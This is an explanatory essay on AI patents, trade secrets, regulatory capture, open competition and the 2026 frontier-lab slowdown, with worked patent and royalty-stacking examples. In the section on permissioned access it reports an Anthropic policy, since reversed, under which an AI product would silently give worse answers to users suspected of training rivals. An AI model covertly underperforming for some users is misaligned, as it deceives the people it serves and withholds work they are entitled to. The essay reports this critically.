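# Open competition, capture and patents in the development of advanced AI

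## What patents do and what it means for AI to be captured

A patent is a right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention. It usually lasts 20 years from the date of application, and a government grants it in return for a published explanation of how the invention works. Technology companies hold many patents on artificial intelligence, which are now part of a larger dispute about who will control the technology. Some people expect a few companies or governments to gain control of advanced AI. They think open competition is the best way to prevent this, and they want to limit AI patents because they think patents help to concentrate power. Their opponents argue that patents fund research and protect newcomers from larger rivals, or that a technology this dangerous should be controlled by a few parties that the public can hold to account.

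### The patent bargain

The usual case for patents starts from the fact that anyone can use a technical idea once it is public, including firms that paid nothing towards finding it. WIPO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide from the United Nations agency for intellectual property, says that without protection, inventors would therefore bring fewer inventions to market and would tend to keep the valuable ones secret. A patent addresses both problems by giving the inventor a period of exclusivity and the public a document that a competent person in the field could follow. In many countries the patent office publishes the application 18 months after filing. Rivals can read it and look for a different route to the same result, and once the patent expires they can use the invention itself.

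Examination takes time, so the owner has exclusivity for less than 20 years. The Congressional Research Service's *Patent Law* (2024), a briefing for the US Congress, puts the American average at 17 or 18 years. That is still a long time in AI. A patent filed on the day OpenAI launched ChatGPT, in November 2022, could run until November 2042. No patent covers the whole world, so an inventor needs a separate grant in each country or region.

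### An invented claim and the tests it must pass

The part of a patent that matters most in a dispute is the claim, the sentence that defines exactly what others may not do. Here is an imaginary one, much simpler than a real one would be:

> A method of training a language model, comprising: (a) using the model to generate several answers to each question in a set; (b) scoring every answer with a second, smaller model; (c) discarding the answers that score below a threshold that rises as training proceeds; and (d) adjusting the first model's parameters using the remaining answers.

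An examiner at the patent office has to decide whether the claim is patent-eligible, meaning the kind of thing the law allows to be patented. US courts exclude laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas, and many countries exclude mathematical methods or computer programs. The imaginary claim has a reasonable chance of qualifying in the United States because it describes a specific change to how training works. A claim on using an ordinary language model to sort insurance forms would have a poor chance.

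The claim must also be new, so it fails if anyone has already published all four steps. In many countries this includes the company's own researchers, so a paper they post online before the filing date can cause the application to be rejected, though some countries allow a grace period of 6 to 12 months.

If an earlier paper had described the same procedure with a fixed threshold, the claim would still be new, since nobody had disclosed a rising one, but the examiner would have to ask whether a person of ordinary skill would have found the change obvious. Machine learning claims are often weak on obviousness. In *AliveCor v Apple*, the appeals court that hears US patent cases upheld a finding that detecting irregular heartbeats with machine learning was obvious, because earlier work had already disclosed using machine learning on heart recordings. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026*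 (2026), a guide whose US chapter was written by the law firm Sidley Austin, contrasts that case with *Intel v Health Discovery*, in which a tribunal of the US patent office rejected an obviousness challenge because no evidence showed that a skilled person would have had a reason to combine the earlier work in that particular way.

Last, the application has to describe the invention well enough for others to reproduce it. Chambers reports that the tribunal of the US patent office rejected one set of AI claims because the application disclosed neither the algorithm nor the way it generated its scores. The tribunal upheld another set where the applicant had identified the type of model, its inputs and outputs, and how to train it. Applicants do not have to hand over their training data. Overly broad claims also make this requirement harder to meet. If the company claimed every method of discarding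 weak answers, it would have to teach every such method. The US Supreme Court stated this principle in a 2023 drug case: "The more one claims, the more one must enable" (quoted in Fraser (2023), *Supreme Court rules invalid Amgen’s patent on cholesterol-lowering drug*).

### Infringement and enforcement

According to Digital Law Online's *An Overview of Patents*, a rival infringes a patent only if it does everything listed in at least one of the patent's claims. A competitor that keeps its threshold fixed omits part of step (c), so on the wording of the claim it does not infringe. If it performs all four steps, it infringes even if its engineers worked out the method themselves and never saw the patent. The U.S. Code's *Infringement of patent* covers "whoever without authority makes, uses, offers to sell, or sells" the invention in the United States, and does not mention copying. A separate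 defence exists for some earlier commercial use. No other legal tool available to an AI developer binds independent inventors in this way, and much of the dispute over AI patents is about this power.

A patent's owner, not the state, has to notice infringement and pay for a lawsuit. Infringement of a training method is hard to notice because the four steps run inside the rival's data centre and customers see only the finished model. US courts can make a defendant hand over its training records, but only after someone has sued.

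A patent owner who wins an infringement suit can collect damages and may obtain an injunction, a court order to stop the infringement. The accused company can argue that its method falls outside the claim, or that the patent office should never have granted the patent. Anyone can also ask the patent office's tribunal to cancel a granted claim as old or obvious, which costs less than a trial. Fighting a bad patent can still be expensive when the legal case against it is strong, and an owner who cannot afford to sue may get little value from a good patent.

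### Trade secrets, copyright and contract

Developers have other ways to protect their work besides patents. In *Who owns artificial intelligence?*, Calvin and Leung (2020) already found them combining patents with trade secrets and open-source licences.

A trade secret is valuable knowledge that its owner keeps confidential. Protection requires no application and has no time limit, but the owner must take reasonable measures to guard the secret, such as access controls and confidentiality agreements. The Congressional Research Service's *Intellectual Property Law* (2026) lists theft, bribery, hacking and breach of a confidentiality agreement among the unlawful ways to acquire a trade secret. Independent discovery is lawful, and so is reverse engineering, which means studying a product to learn how it works. Copyright protects an author's expression but not the ideas or methods expressed,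 and for most works it lasts until 70 years after the author's death. A contract can restrict almost anything the parties agree on, but it generally binds only them.

The table sets out how these rights apply to the parts of an AI model under US law.

| Part of the model | Copyright | Patent | Trade secret | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Yes, for human-written code, though not for what the code does | Possible, for the method that the code carries out | Yes, while confidential | Yes, through a licence |
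| Weights (the trained parameters) | Unlikely | Unlikely, since bare numbers do not qualify | Yes, until release | Common, of uncertain force |
| Training method | No | Possible, if it passes the tests | Yes, while confidential | Yes, through confidentiality agreements |
| Output | Only for what a human author contributed | Only if a human conceived the invention | Little, once users have it | Common, of uncertain force |

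Although a model's weights are the product of an expensive training run, patents and copyright barely protect them. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) argues that copyright probably fails because the weights are functional and because an automated process creates them, so they lack a human author. No US court had directly decided the question by the middle of 2026. The French law firm Dreyfus (2026) reaches much the same conclusion, finding that no single right fits a trained model and that secrecy protects it best. In 2023, Meta sent copyright takedown requests to websites hosting unofficial copies of its Llama model, but it gave up as the copies multiplied and recipients began to contest the requests.

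A developer can patent a training method or keep it secret, but not both, because a patent requires publication. A developer that chooses secrecy has no claim against a rival who independently discovers the same method. Many developers patent selected improvements and keep their data, weights and know-how confidential.

A model's output leaks knowledge that secrecy cannot easily protect. A competitor can put millions of questions to the model and train its own on the answers, a practice known as distillation. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* reports that Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It is debatable whether distillation is theft of a trade secret or ordinary reverse engineering. Mondaq's copy of the article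 compares it to buying a product and taking it apart, but also presents the view that distillation extracts something deeper than a finished good.

Developers try to close the gap by contract. Terms of use from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have all forbidden customers from using the service or its output to build competing models. Henderson and Lemley doubt that courts would enforce such terms. As of early 2025, they knew of no developer that had gone to court over them, though some had suspended accounts.

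Similar terms appear in the licences of some open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Most of these models come without their training code or data, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), though people often call them "open source". The law firm Cooley, in *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), warns businesses that some open-weight licences restrict commercial use or the training of competing models. However, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 61.4% of the 500 leading models it examined had permissive licences, which do not impose such restrictions.

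### Three meanings of capture

Corporate capture means that a few companies control a technology and shape the rules about it to serve their own interests. Government capture means that a government controls who may build or use the technology and uses it for its own ends, such as spying on its opponents. Regulatory capture is the process by which a regulated industry comes to steer its regulator, often to keep rivals out. It is one way corporate capture can happen.

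These labels are hard to apply to a proposal because its effects depend on how people run the arrangement over years. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) describes two proposals from the summer of 2026: a White House plan to vet the most advanced models before their wide release, and a standards body to test such models, which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed and other AI leaders endorsed. A vetting office could keep dangerous models off the market, but it could also withhold approval from companies the government dislikes. Industry leaders who help design the tests may know best what to test for, but they may also choose tests that only a large company can afford to pass.

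Market share, influence over rules and political power are different things, though arguments about capture often treat them as one. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) recounts how AT&T, which once had a monopoly on long-distance telephone calls in the United States, was forced by a 1956 antitrust settlement to license its patents free of charge. An industry of many small firms, by contrast, can influence its regulator through a trade association. Power over society at large, including elections, the police or what people get to read, requires neither market dominance nor influence over a regulator. A government could have that power while dozens of AI suppliers compete for its contracts, and breaking up a dominant developer would not restrain it.

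### Who builds frontier models at the end of 2026

Only a few companies are frontier developers, which build the most capable general AI models of their time. In August 2026 the Chinese outlet TMTPost, in *四位掌权者，四种命运* ("Four power-holders, four fates"), named four American giants: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, and xAI, which had merged with the rocket company SpaceX. By late November Parekh (2026), in *AI*, described a race between just Anthropic, with about $81 billion in annualised revenue, and OpenAI, with about $70 billion. Each was worth more than a trillion dollars, and they had committed to buy $895 billion and $750 billion of computing power, respectively. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek compete with them on price and partly by releasing open weights. A market with so few leaders is concentrated by any ordinary definition, but the leaders are closely matched, so there is some support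 both for fears of a monopoly and for the view that competition is vigorous.

### The argument in steps

The case for limiting AI patents as a protection against capture has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI will be very powerful, so whoever controls it will have great power over others.
2. Control of AI tends to concentrate in a few companies or governments.
3. Open competition prevents this concentration.
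4. Patents work against open competition.
5. Therefore governments should limit patents on AI.

Readers can accept or reject each premise separately, and the premises rest on different kinds of evidence. Premise 1 is a forecast, and it has gained support. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports growing fears that AI will soon be able to train its own more powerful successors without human help. Someone who expects AI to remain an ordinary industry can reject Premise 1 and still dislike AI patents for ordinary economic reasons.

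For premise 2, Corrigan names four chokepoints that large technology companies can use to hold back rivals: computing resources, data, access to models, and the channels that bring products to customers. His evidence concerns markets and does not show that the same companies will gain political power. Patents are not among the four, which matters for premise 4.

Premise 3 is weaker than it sounds. Corrigan favours competition, but he cites a well-known economic finding that competition raises innovation only up to a point, after which thin profits and quick imitation discourage investment. That finding is about how much firms invent and does not show whether competition keeps power dispersed. Someone who accepts the first two premises but rejects this one may prefer a few developers under strict public control.

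Defenders of patents dispute premise 4. WIPO argues that without a patent, a larger company may copy a small company's product and sell it more cheaply. If that is true of AI, patents help competition and the argument supports the opposite conclusion.

The four premises are not enough to establish the conclusion. The harm to research from limiting patents might outweigh the benefit to competition, and antitrust law might be a better way to protect competition. Developers who lost patent protection could also keep more of their methods secret, and the public would then lose the disclosure that patents are meant to secure.

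## The case for open competition against corporate and government control

Supporters of open competition do not want a few companies or a government to decide who may use, study and build on the most capable AI models. Two essays from July 2026 make this case. Andy Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* is mostly about companies, while Christian Catalini's *Intelligence wants to be free* is mostly about government approval. Konwinski is a computer scientist who co-founded the software firm Databricks. Catalini is an economist who helped design Libra, a digital currency that Facebook announced in 2019 and later gave up after regulators objected.

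### Joining the frontier by permission

Konwinski grants that advanced AI could help people mount cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and he understands why others want to restrict access, but he worries about who would then control it. Training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars, and computing power is scarce. The universities that produced much of the research behind modern AI have little access to the systems built on it, so a scientist who wants to work at the frontier has to join one of a few secretive companies, a situation he calls a "permissioned frontier".

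Konwinski's example is an Anthropic policy under which the company's product could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing AI systems. Researchers protested, largely because the users would not have known, and Anthropic reversed the policy. Konwinski thinks the secrecy was a lesser problem than the company's assumption that "the decision was theirs to make".

Anthropic's position has some merit, since few sellers help competitors copy their products. But a researcher whom Anthropic turns away cannot simply switch to a rival, because rivals' terms of use have included similar bans.

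Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview shows how much an organization can gain from early access to a restricted model. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic judged the model too good at finding unknown software flaws to release to the public, and gave chosen partners early access. One was Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. According to the law firm Cravath's newsletter, *Artificial Intelligence Industry Developments* (2026), Mozilla used the model to fix 423 serious security bugs in April, compared with a monthly average of just over 20 in 2025. Restricting the release did some good, because defenders could patch their software before attackers had the same tool. But it also let a private company decide who got a very large advantage.

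Konwinski argues that secrecy makes AI less safe in the long run. He says medicine, aviation and engineering improved because talented people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. The history of aviation supports open inquiry into failures, but not free entry to the market. Investigators publish what they learn from crashes, but a regulator must certify an airliner's design before anyone may sell it.

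He also appeals to the history of the internet. He argues that telephone and computer companies had every incentive to build a closed network, and that it stayed open because of choices made by individuals. Vint Cerf helped develop the protocols that let separate networks exchange data, and Tim Berners-Lee designed the web so that anyone could build on it. Cloud computing and much of the modern software industry followed. The comparison is limited because copying a protocol costs almost nothing, whereas a frontier model, by his own account, costs billions to train. Open protocols also did not stop Google from dominating search.

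### Approval as a way of picking winners

Catalini argues that when a company needs official approval for a model and there is no clear technical standard for granting it, the company's prospects depend on what officials think of it. Approval then becomes a way to "pick winners" and keep newcomers out. It also gives a developer "someone to blame if a model goes rogue", namely the office that approved it. People and firms without access to the best models would fall behind those with it, in what he calls an "intelligence caste system".

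This argument rests on Catalini's view that markets are justified because talent, effort and ingenuity lead to success in them, with some friction. Once success depends on a tool that a company or an administration hands out, in his view, favour and influence replace the profit motive, and the United States starts to resemble China's planned economy.

Economists made the general argument for open competition long before AI. Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no central planner can collect everything people know about their own circumstances, while prices let people act on that scattered knowledge. Catalini updates this argument, writing that every person has experience that no AI system has yet measured.

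The best-known earlier statement about AI itself is *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. He wanted governments to let large companies, start-ups and open-source projects build AI as fast as they could. He opposed a "government-protected cartel" of large companies, and he thought governments should neither obstruct nor subsidize start-ups. Like most people in this argument, he had a financial stake in it, because his firm invests in technology start-ups.

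Much of Catalini's objection depends on the lack of a standard. A published test with a known pass mark would leave officials less room for favours. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued along these lines in a public exchange with the investor Gavin Baker, who considers AI too dangerous to centralise. Amodei wrote that people who equate regulation with capture underrate how far fair and objective institutions can spread power. Courts and published rules can do this, but it is much less clear that anyone can write a lasting test for a technology that changes every few months. A vague test would give discretion back to officials.

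### How an industry captures its regulator

George Stigler gave the theory of regulatory capture its standard form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A few large firms each gain enough from a favourable rule to pay for lobbyists, while millions of customers each lose too little to do the same.

Applied to AI, the mechanism has four steps. The leading companies warn that the technology is dangerous. Legislators who believe them need technical advice, and most of the people who can give it work for those companies, so the companies help write the rules. The rules then require things the leaders already do or can easily pay for, such as teams of testers, outside audits and secure buildings. Newcomers cannot afford these, so they sell to a leader or never start.

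Third, suppose that complying with a rule costs $20 million a year whatever the size of the company. That is about 0.025% of Anthropic's annualised revenue, but half the revenue of a start-up that takes in $40 million. The leader could sincerely dislike the rule and still gain from it if the rule hurts its rivals more.

Plenty of evidence supports the first two steps. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei likens political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. If legislatures are that slow, the companies are the obvious source of draft legislation, and Amodei has since offered principles for it. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry with little sympathy for free markets, also describes large technology firms bending the law in their favour and co-opting political processes in *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*.

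None of this shows that the warnings are false. The economist Bruce Yandle pointed out in 1983 that bans on Sunday alcohol sales had two groups of supporters, Baptists who thought drinking was wrong and bootleggers who sold illegal alcohol when the shops were shut. Andreessen used the comparison to describe executives who call for AI regulation. But the bootleggers' profits had no bearing on whether the Baptists were right about drinking. Similarly, a rule could enrich OpenAI and still prevent a disaster. It could also shut out newcomers even if Amodei sincerely believes his warnings.

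### The taxi comparison

Critics of regulation often cite New York's taxis. In 1937 the city limited the number of cabs by requiring each one to carry a medallion, a metal plate that served as its licence. The city had a good reason for the limit, since too many drivers were competing for too few fares during the Depression. But the number of medallions stayed below 14,000 for more than seventy years. Owners could sell them or leave them to their children, and by 2014 a medallion cost about $1 million, which gave owners a strong interest in preventing the city from issuing more.

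Two features of the taxi case apply well to AI. The public had a real problem when the city made the rule, and the rule remained after the problem was gone because the people who benefited from it had more reason to defend it than anyone else had to oppose it. The case also shows that capture does not require a giant company, since many owners held only one or two medallions.

In other respects, the comparison with taxi medallions is weak. The city capped the number of taxis, while current proposals for AI set conditions that any number of developers could in principle meet. An AI company also cannot sell its approval to someone else, as a medallion owner could. More important, the medallion was almost the entire barrier to entry, because anyone with a car and a driving licence could otherwise have run a taxi. A newcomer to frontier AI needs billions of dollars for computing power with or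 without a regulator, so abolishing every AI rule would remove a much smaller share of the barrier.

Uber and Lyft avoided buying medallions by running their cars under the rules for a different class of hired vehicle, and within a few years the price of a medallion had collapsed. Catalini expects something similar in AI. He writes that open networks do win in the end, but "never in the format that resembles" the centralised product they replace. Linux, the open-source operating system, for example, failed to displace its rivals on desktop computers but later came to run the cloud.

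### The RAISE Act and its revenue threshold

The main reply to the capture argument is that legislators can exempt small companies, as New York has done. Its RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, covers large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and they can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation.

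A start-up with $40 million in revenue owes nothing under this law. It could grow more than tenfold before the duties began, and it would still have less than a hundredth of the revenue of OpenAI or Anthropic. Even then, the hypothetical $20 million bill would be only 4% of its revenue. The third step therefore fails for the newcomers the capture argument is about, and the law adds a small cost only for the leaders.

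Defenders of open competition can answer that legislators who have regulated large companies may later lower the thresholds and extend the rules to small ones. That is a fair worry about the future, but it isn't evidence about the Act as it stands. A better answer is that the Act requires companies to publish and report but doesn't make them wait for permission, which is what Catalini objects to. If a government had to approve each frontier model before release, an exemption for small companies would help them only until they built a frontier model themselves.

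### Approval, procurement and the Pentagon

A government can gain control of AI without owning a developer, for example by insisting on seeing models before the public does. According to Cravath, by May 2026 Google, Microsoft and SpaceX had reportedly followed Anthropic in agreeing to give the US government early access to unreleased models so that it could look for national security risks. President Trump postponed signing an order that would have asked companies to preview certain models with the government, saying he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. That summer, the White House revived the idea in its plan to vet the most advanced models. An article on the investment site Webull describes a bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, that would let regulators order a slowdown.

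Most of these arrangements are formally voluntary, but critics fear that a company that needs export permits, contracts and goodwill from the government will treat a White House request as an order.

Governments can also exert control through purchasing. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, while Anthropic wanted to keep contractual limits against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Besides taking its business elsewhere, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems, and Anthropic sued. By May, Cravath reports, eight AI companies, not including Anthropic, had agreed to do classified work, and the Pentagon said all of them had accepted the "any lawful use" terms.

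The phrase makes the law, rather than the contract, the limit on what the military may do with a model. Some people will think this is right, because an elected government answers to voters, unlike Anthropic, and because Konwinski's complaint about a company that assumes the decision is its own applies here too. Others will reply that there is little law on AI surveillance, that few outsiders can check what happens in classified work, and that the supplier's refusal was one of the few restraints left.

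Competition helped Anthropic to refuse in this episode, because the company had other customers. Its revenue was on track to reach an annual rate of $50 billion in June, up from $9 billion in December. But competition also made the refusal less effective, since eight other suppliers were ready to accept the terms. In a crowded market, each developer is freer to refuse a government that might misuse AI, but the government can turn to another developer. Free-market writers have a good objection to the supply-chain label, which punished a company for declining a sale, but they have less to say about the eight companies that accepted the terms.

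### The slowdown of September 2026

In the summer of 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They said that each company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the game theorists' name for this situation. Every company might prefer that all of them slow down, but each can gain by racing if the others slow down and loses by holding back if they don't, so all of them race.

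On Saturday, September 12, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on a slower pace. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed the same day. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four largest developers had endorsed a slowdown within nine hours.

The executives endorsed a direction, but *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the fullest account of the day, describes an essay and a set of public replies, with no signed document and no agreed speed. The executives also disagreed about the law. Amodei wanted the government to mediate, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting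 work.

Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent all other paying subscribers in the country. They allege that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to coordinate a slowdown, and that subscribers will get less for their money as a result. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also argues that AI could kill everyone if society leaves safety to "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies. The four companies did not immediately comment, and the plaintiffs have not yet proven any of their claims.

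Plaintiffs first have to show that there was an agreement. A company is free to slow down on its own, and US courts do not infer a conspiracy merely because rivals behave alike. It is not obvious that three executives who praise a competitor's essay have promised him anything. But most plaintiffs in such cases start with less evidence than a public proposal followed within hours by public acceptances.

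If a court did find an agreement, good intentions might not make it lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on price competition among members by arguing that cheap engineering would produce dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had chosen competition, and an industry could not decide for itself that competition was too dangerous. The AI companies could try to distinguish their case by pointing to shared safety standards, which the law often permits, but an agreement simply to develop more slowly looks a lot like the engineers' rule.

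The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation or an exemption. They would have little basis to, because since 1961 the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying from antitrust claims, even when its purpose is to harm a competitor. This gap matters for the whole capture argument because four rivals may be breaking the law if they privately agree to restrict their output, but they have a constitutional right to lobby Congress to impose the same restriction on everyone.

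That month, Trump rejected the calls for regulation and asked why the industry's leaders would want rules that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Stigler would have answered that they expected the rules to hurt others more. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption, because they could collude and stifle competition.

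How a slowdown affects smaller developers depends on whom it binds. If only the four leaders slow down, the companies behind them, including the Chinese ones, can catch up, which a cartel would have little reason to want. A law that holds everyone to the same pace would preserve the leaders' lead. The July statement gives some evidence against a purely selfish motive, because its signatories include John Schulman, chief scientist of the smaller developer Thinking Machines. He wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

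Amodei has since proposed more specific principles for legislation, which *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out. They include risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors with little human help. Audits and outside evaluators impose fixed costs that weigh on a small company, so an exemption like New York's would make a large difference. An exemption from the speed limit would be harder to defend on safety grounds, since a small company that automated its research could become dangerous quickly.

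### Whether free markets need protection from monopoly

The leading AI companies may lack competitors even if the government does not protect them. Corrigan expects the AI industry to become less competitive over time, because its supply chain and its preference for ever larger systems favour the established technology companies. The leaders also depend on one another. Cravath reports that Anthropic rents the entire capacity of a SpaceX data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Anthropic has also accepted $40 billion in investment from Google, its competitor and part-owner, and promised to buy $200 billion of Google's chips and cloud services over five years.

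Catalini thinks the market will deal with this. In his view, the model is no longer the part of the business that a company can defend. Open-source models are close behind, and a firm with good data about its field and good ways of checking an AI's work can get the same results without depending on a large developer. OpenAI's and Anthropic's current revenues are evidence against his view. But his claim is about the long term, and IBM's revenues looked just as solid before the personal computer.

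Someone who distrusts regulators but is less patient could turn to antitrust law. Judges decide antitrust cases after the conduct has happened, so nobody needs permission to release a product, and private plaintiffs can sue without an agency's help, as the four subscribers did. But American antitrust law punishes agreements between rivals and the abuse of a dominant position. It doesn't punish a company for becoming dominant by building something better. If frontier AI ends up with one or two suppliers simply because training costs so much, a court may find nothing to remedy.

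Konwinski does want state funding. He rejects "openness at all costs" and proposes a research commons, a shared institution with its own frontier-scale computing power and access to the best models, funded by governments, philanthropists and willing companies. Andreessen, by contrast, wanted no public help for anyone. A public body that rations computing power is also a gatekeeper, which raises the question of who would decide which researchers get time on the machines. Konwinski concedes that the commons could not match the budgets of the largest companies, but he hopes that scarcity will push its researchers towards designs that the companies have overlooked.

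The barriers he and Catalini describe are money, computing power and official approval, and neither mentions patents. But a patent owner can also refuse permission, so anyone who accepts their objection to gatekeepers has some reason to be suspicious of patents.

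## The case for limiting patents in AI

Catalini objects to government offices that decide which AI models may go on sale. A patent office has a related power, since each patent it grants lets one party forbid everyone else to use a method. Some libertarians therefore regard patents as state-granted monopolies. The lawyer Stephan Kinsella gave a well-known version of this view in *Against Intellectual Property* (2001). He argued that people need property rights in land and machines because two people cannot use the same field or computer at once, but that ideas have no such limit. If two companies train their models in the same way, neither takes anything from the other, and a patent on the method only restricts what one of them may do with its own computers.

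Other defenders of free markets, such as Ayn Rand, disagree. She supported patents because she thought a person's right to the product of his mind was the basis of all property. A patent also grants a monopoly only over a method, so rivals can still compete if other methods work as well. The practical arguments for limits matter more, and the simplest concerns patents that leave rivals no other method.

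### One patent over a whole field

A rival could avoid the imaginary patent on a rising threshold by keeping its threshold fixed. Suppose instead that the patent office had allowed a claim on training a language model with any answers that another model has scored. Rivals would have no easy way around it, and the owner would not have to offer them a licence. They could argue that the patent does not explain how to do everything such a broad claim covers, but they would have to pay for a legal challenge.

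Richard Stallman, the programmer who founded the free software movement, collected cases of this kind. His main example in the talk *Software Patents* (Stallman, 2002) is public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. A US patent covered the idea until 1997. According to Stallman, the owners' threats stopped several programs before anyone could use them, and one that survived, PGP, had to be restricted to non-commercial use. Lotus and Netscape sold products that used public-key encryption under licence, so his claim that the patent "largely blocked" the technique in the United States is too strong. But the patent owners still decided who could enter the field and on what terms, which is close to Konwinski's complaint about frontier AI.

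Another of Stallman's cases involved a family business that made gambling machines for casinos. A competitor with a patent on networked computers that each offered more than one game told the family to shut down. Stallman considered the idea obvious, and a judge might have agreed, but the family could not afford to go to court.

The economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine give an older example in *The Case Against Patents* (2013). They write that the Wright brothers modestly improved existing flight technology and then used their patents to hold back American aviation for nearly 20 years. The dates suggest a shorter period, since the Wrights received their main patent in 1906 and the US government pushed manufacturers into sharing their patents in 1917. Even 11 years would be a very long time in AI. OpenAI was founded 11 years ago, in December 2015.

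### Patent thickets and royalty stacking

Narrow patents can also be a problem in large numbers. A patent thicket is a set of overlapping patents, held by different owners, that a product maker must all license. Stallman contrasts software with medicine, where a patent on a chemical formula covers one product. A large program combines thousands of ideas, and other people may have patented any of them. He imagines that European governments in the 1700s had granted patents on musical ideas, and that Beethoven would have found it harder to write a symphony that infringed no patents than to write a good one.

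Stallman's estimate of the problem's size is less reliable. In 2004 the lawyer Dan Ravicher found 283 US patents that appeared to cover ideas in Linux, the core of a widely used operating system. In *Giving the Software Field Protection from Patents*, Stallman (2012) reports that Linux made up about 0.25% of the complete system and scales up Ravicher's count to roughly 100,000 patents. This assumes that each part of the system infringes different patents, but one patent could easily cover many parts. No court had tested the 283 patents, and Linux went on to run most cloud servers. The number of patents in a thicket is a poor measure of the harm unless their owners try to enforce them.

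When a program needs licences for several patents, the fees add up, a problem called royalty stacking. The owner of a patent on the order in which a spreadsheet recalculates its cells demanded 5% of gross sales. A program that needed 20 licences at that rate would owe its entire revenue, and Stallman says business people told him that two or three would make most companies fail.

Combined licence fees are a worse problem than simple addition suggests, because each patent owner sets a fee without considering its effect on the other owners. Boldrin and Levine describe this effect, and the French mathematician Augustin Cournot worked out the underlying problem in 1838. Suppose customers buy Q = 100 − p units of an AI service at price p. The providers' only costs are licence fees, and competition forces them to sell at cost, so the price equals the sum of the fees. An owner who charges r therefore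 earns r × (100 − r − the other owners' fees). The most profitable fee is half of what remains after subtracting the other fees from 100. If all n owners follow this rule, each charges 100/(n + 1).

| Independent owners | Fee charged by each | Price | Units sold | Owners' combined income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 4 | 20 | 80 | 20 | 1,600 |
| 9 | 10 | 90 | 10 | 900 |
| 19 | 5 | 95 | 5 | 475 |

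Four owners together charge customers more than a single monopolist would, and they earn less in total. None has a reason to cut its fee first, because if one lowers its fee from 20 to 19, sales rise to 21 and its own income falls from 400 to 399, while each of the other three gains 20.

The example assumes that the service needs every patent. An owner has much less power if developers can drop a feature or use another method. Owners can also agree to offer all their patents for a single fee, which in this example would bring the price back down to 50.

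Large companies often avoid the fees by licensing their patents to each other. In 1990, IBM had about 9,000 US patents and valued its access to other companies' patents at ten times the royalties it collected, according to an article in its magazine that Stallman cites. A start-up with three patents has little to trade, so a patent thicket hurts newcomers most. This is the most direct way patents could help to concentrate AI in a few companies.

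Trading patents doesn't work against a patent assertion entity, a firm that earns money by enforcing patents and makes no product that uses them. A company it sues has no product to countersue over. In 2006 one such firm, NTP, threatened to have the BlackBerry network shut down, and BlackBerry's maker paid it $612.5 million. The Wilson Quarterly (2013) reports that a court later invalidated the patent and NTP kept the money.

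An earlier draft of the economists' article, Boldrin and Levine (2012), contains a small model of how such claims discourage product development. The numbers used here are added for illustration. Two companies can each spend 65 to build a product. A company alone in the market earns 100, and if both enter, each earns 70. Without patents, both build and each makes a profit of 5. Now suppose patents cost nothing, and a company with a patent but no product can claim 40 from a company that has a product. If one company builds, the other does better to stay out and collect 40 than to build and make 5. The builder keeps only 60 of its 100, which is less than the 65 it spent, so neither company builds. A smaller claim or a cheaper product would change the result, and the model leaves out any benefits patents might have.

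### Innovation that builds on earlier innovation

Some patents may slow progress even when the owner is willing to license. *Sequential innovation, patents, and imitation* (Bessen and Maskin, 2009) compares a single invention with a series in which each invention builds on the last.

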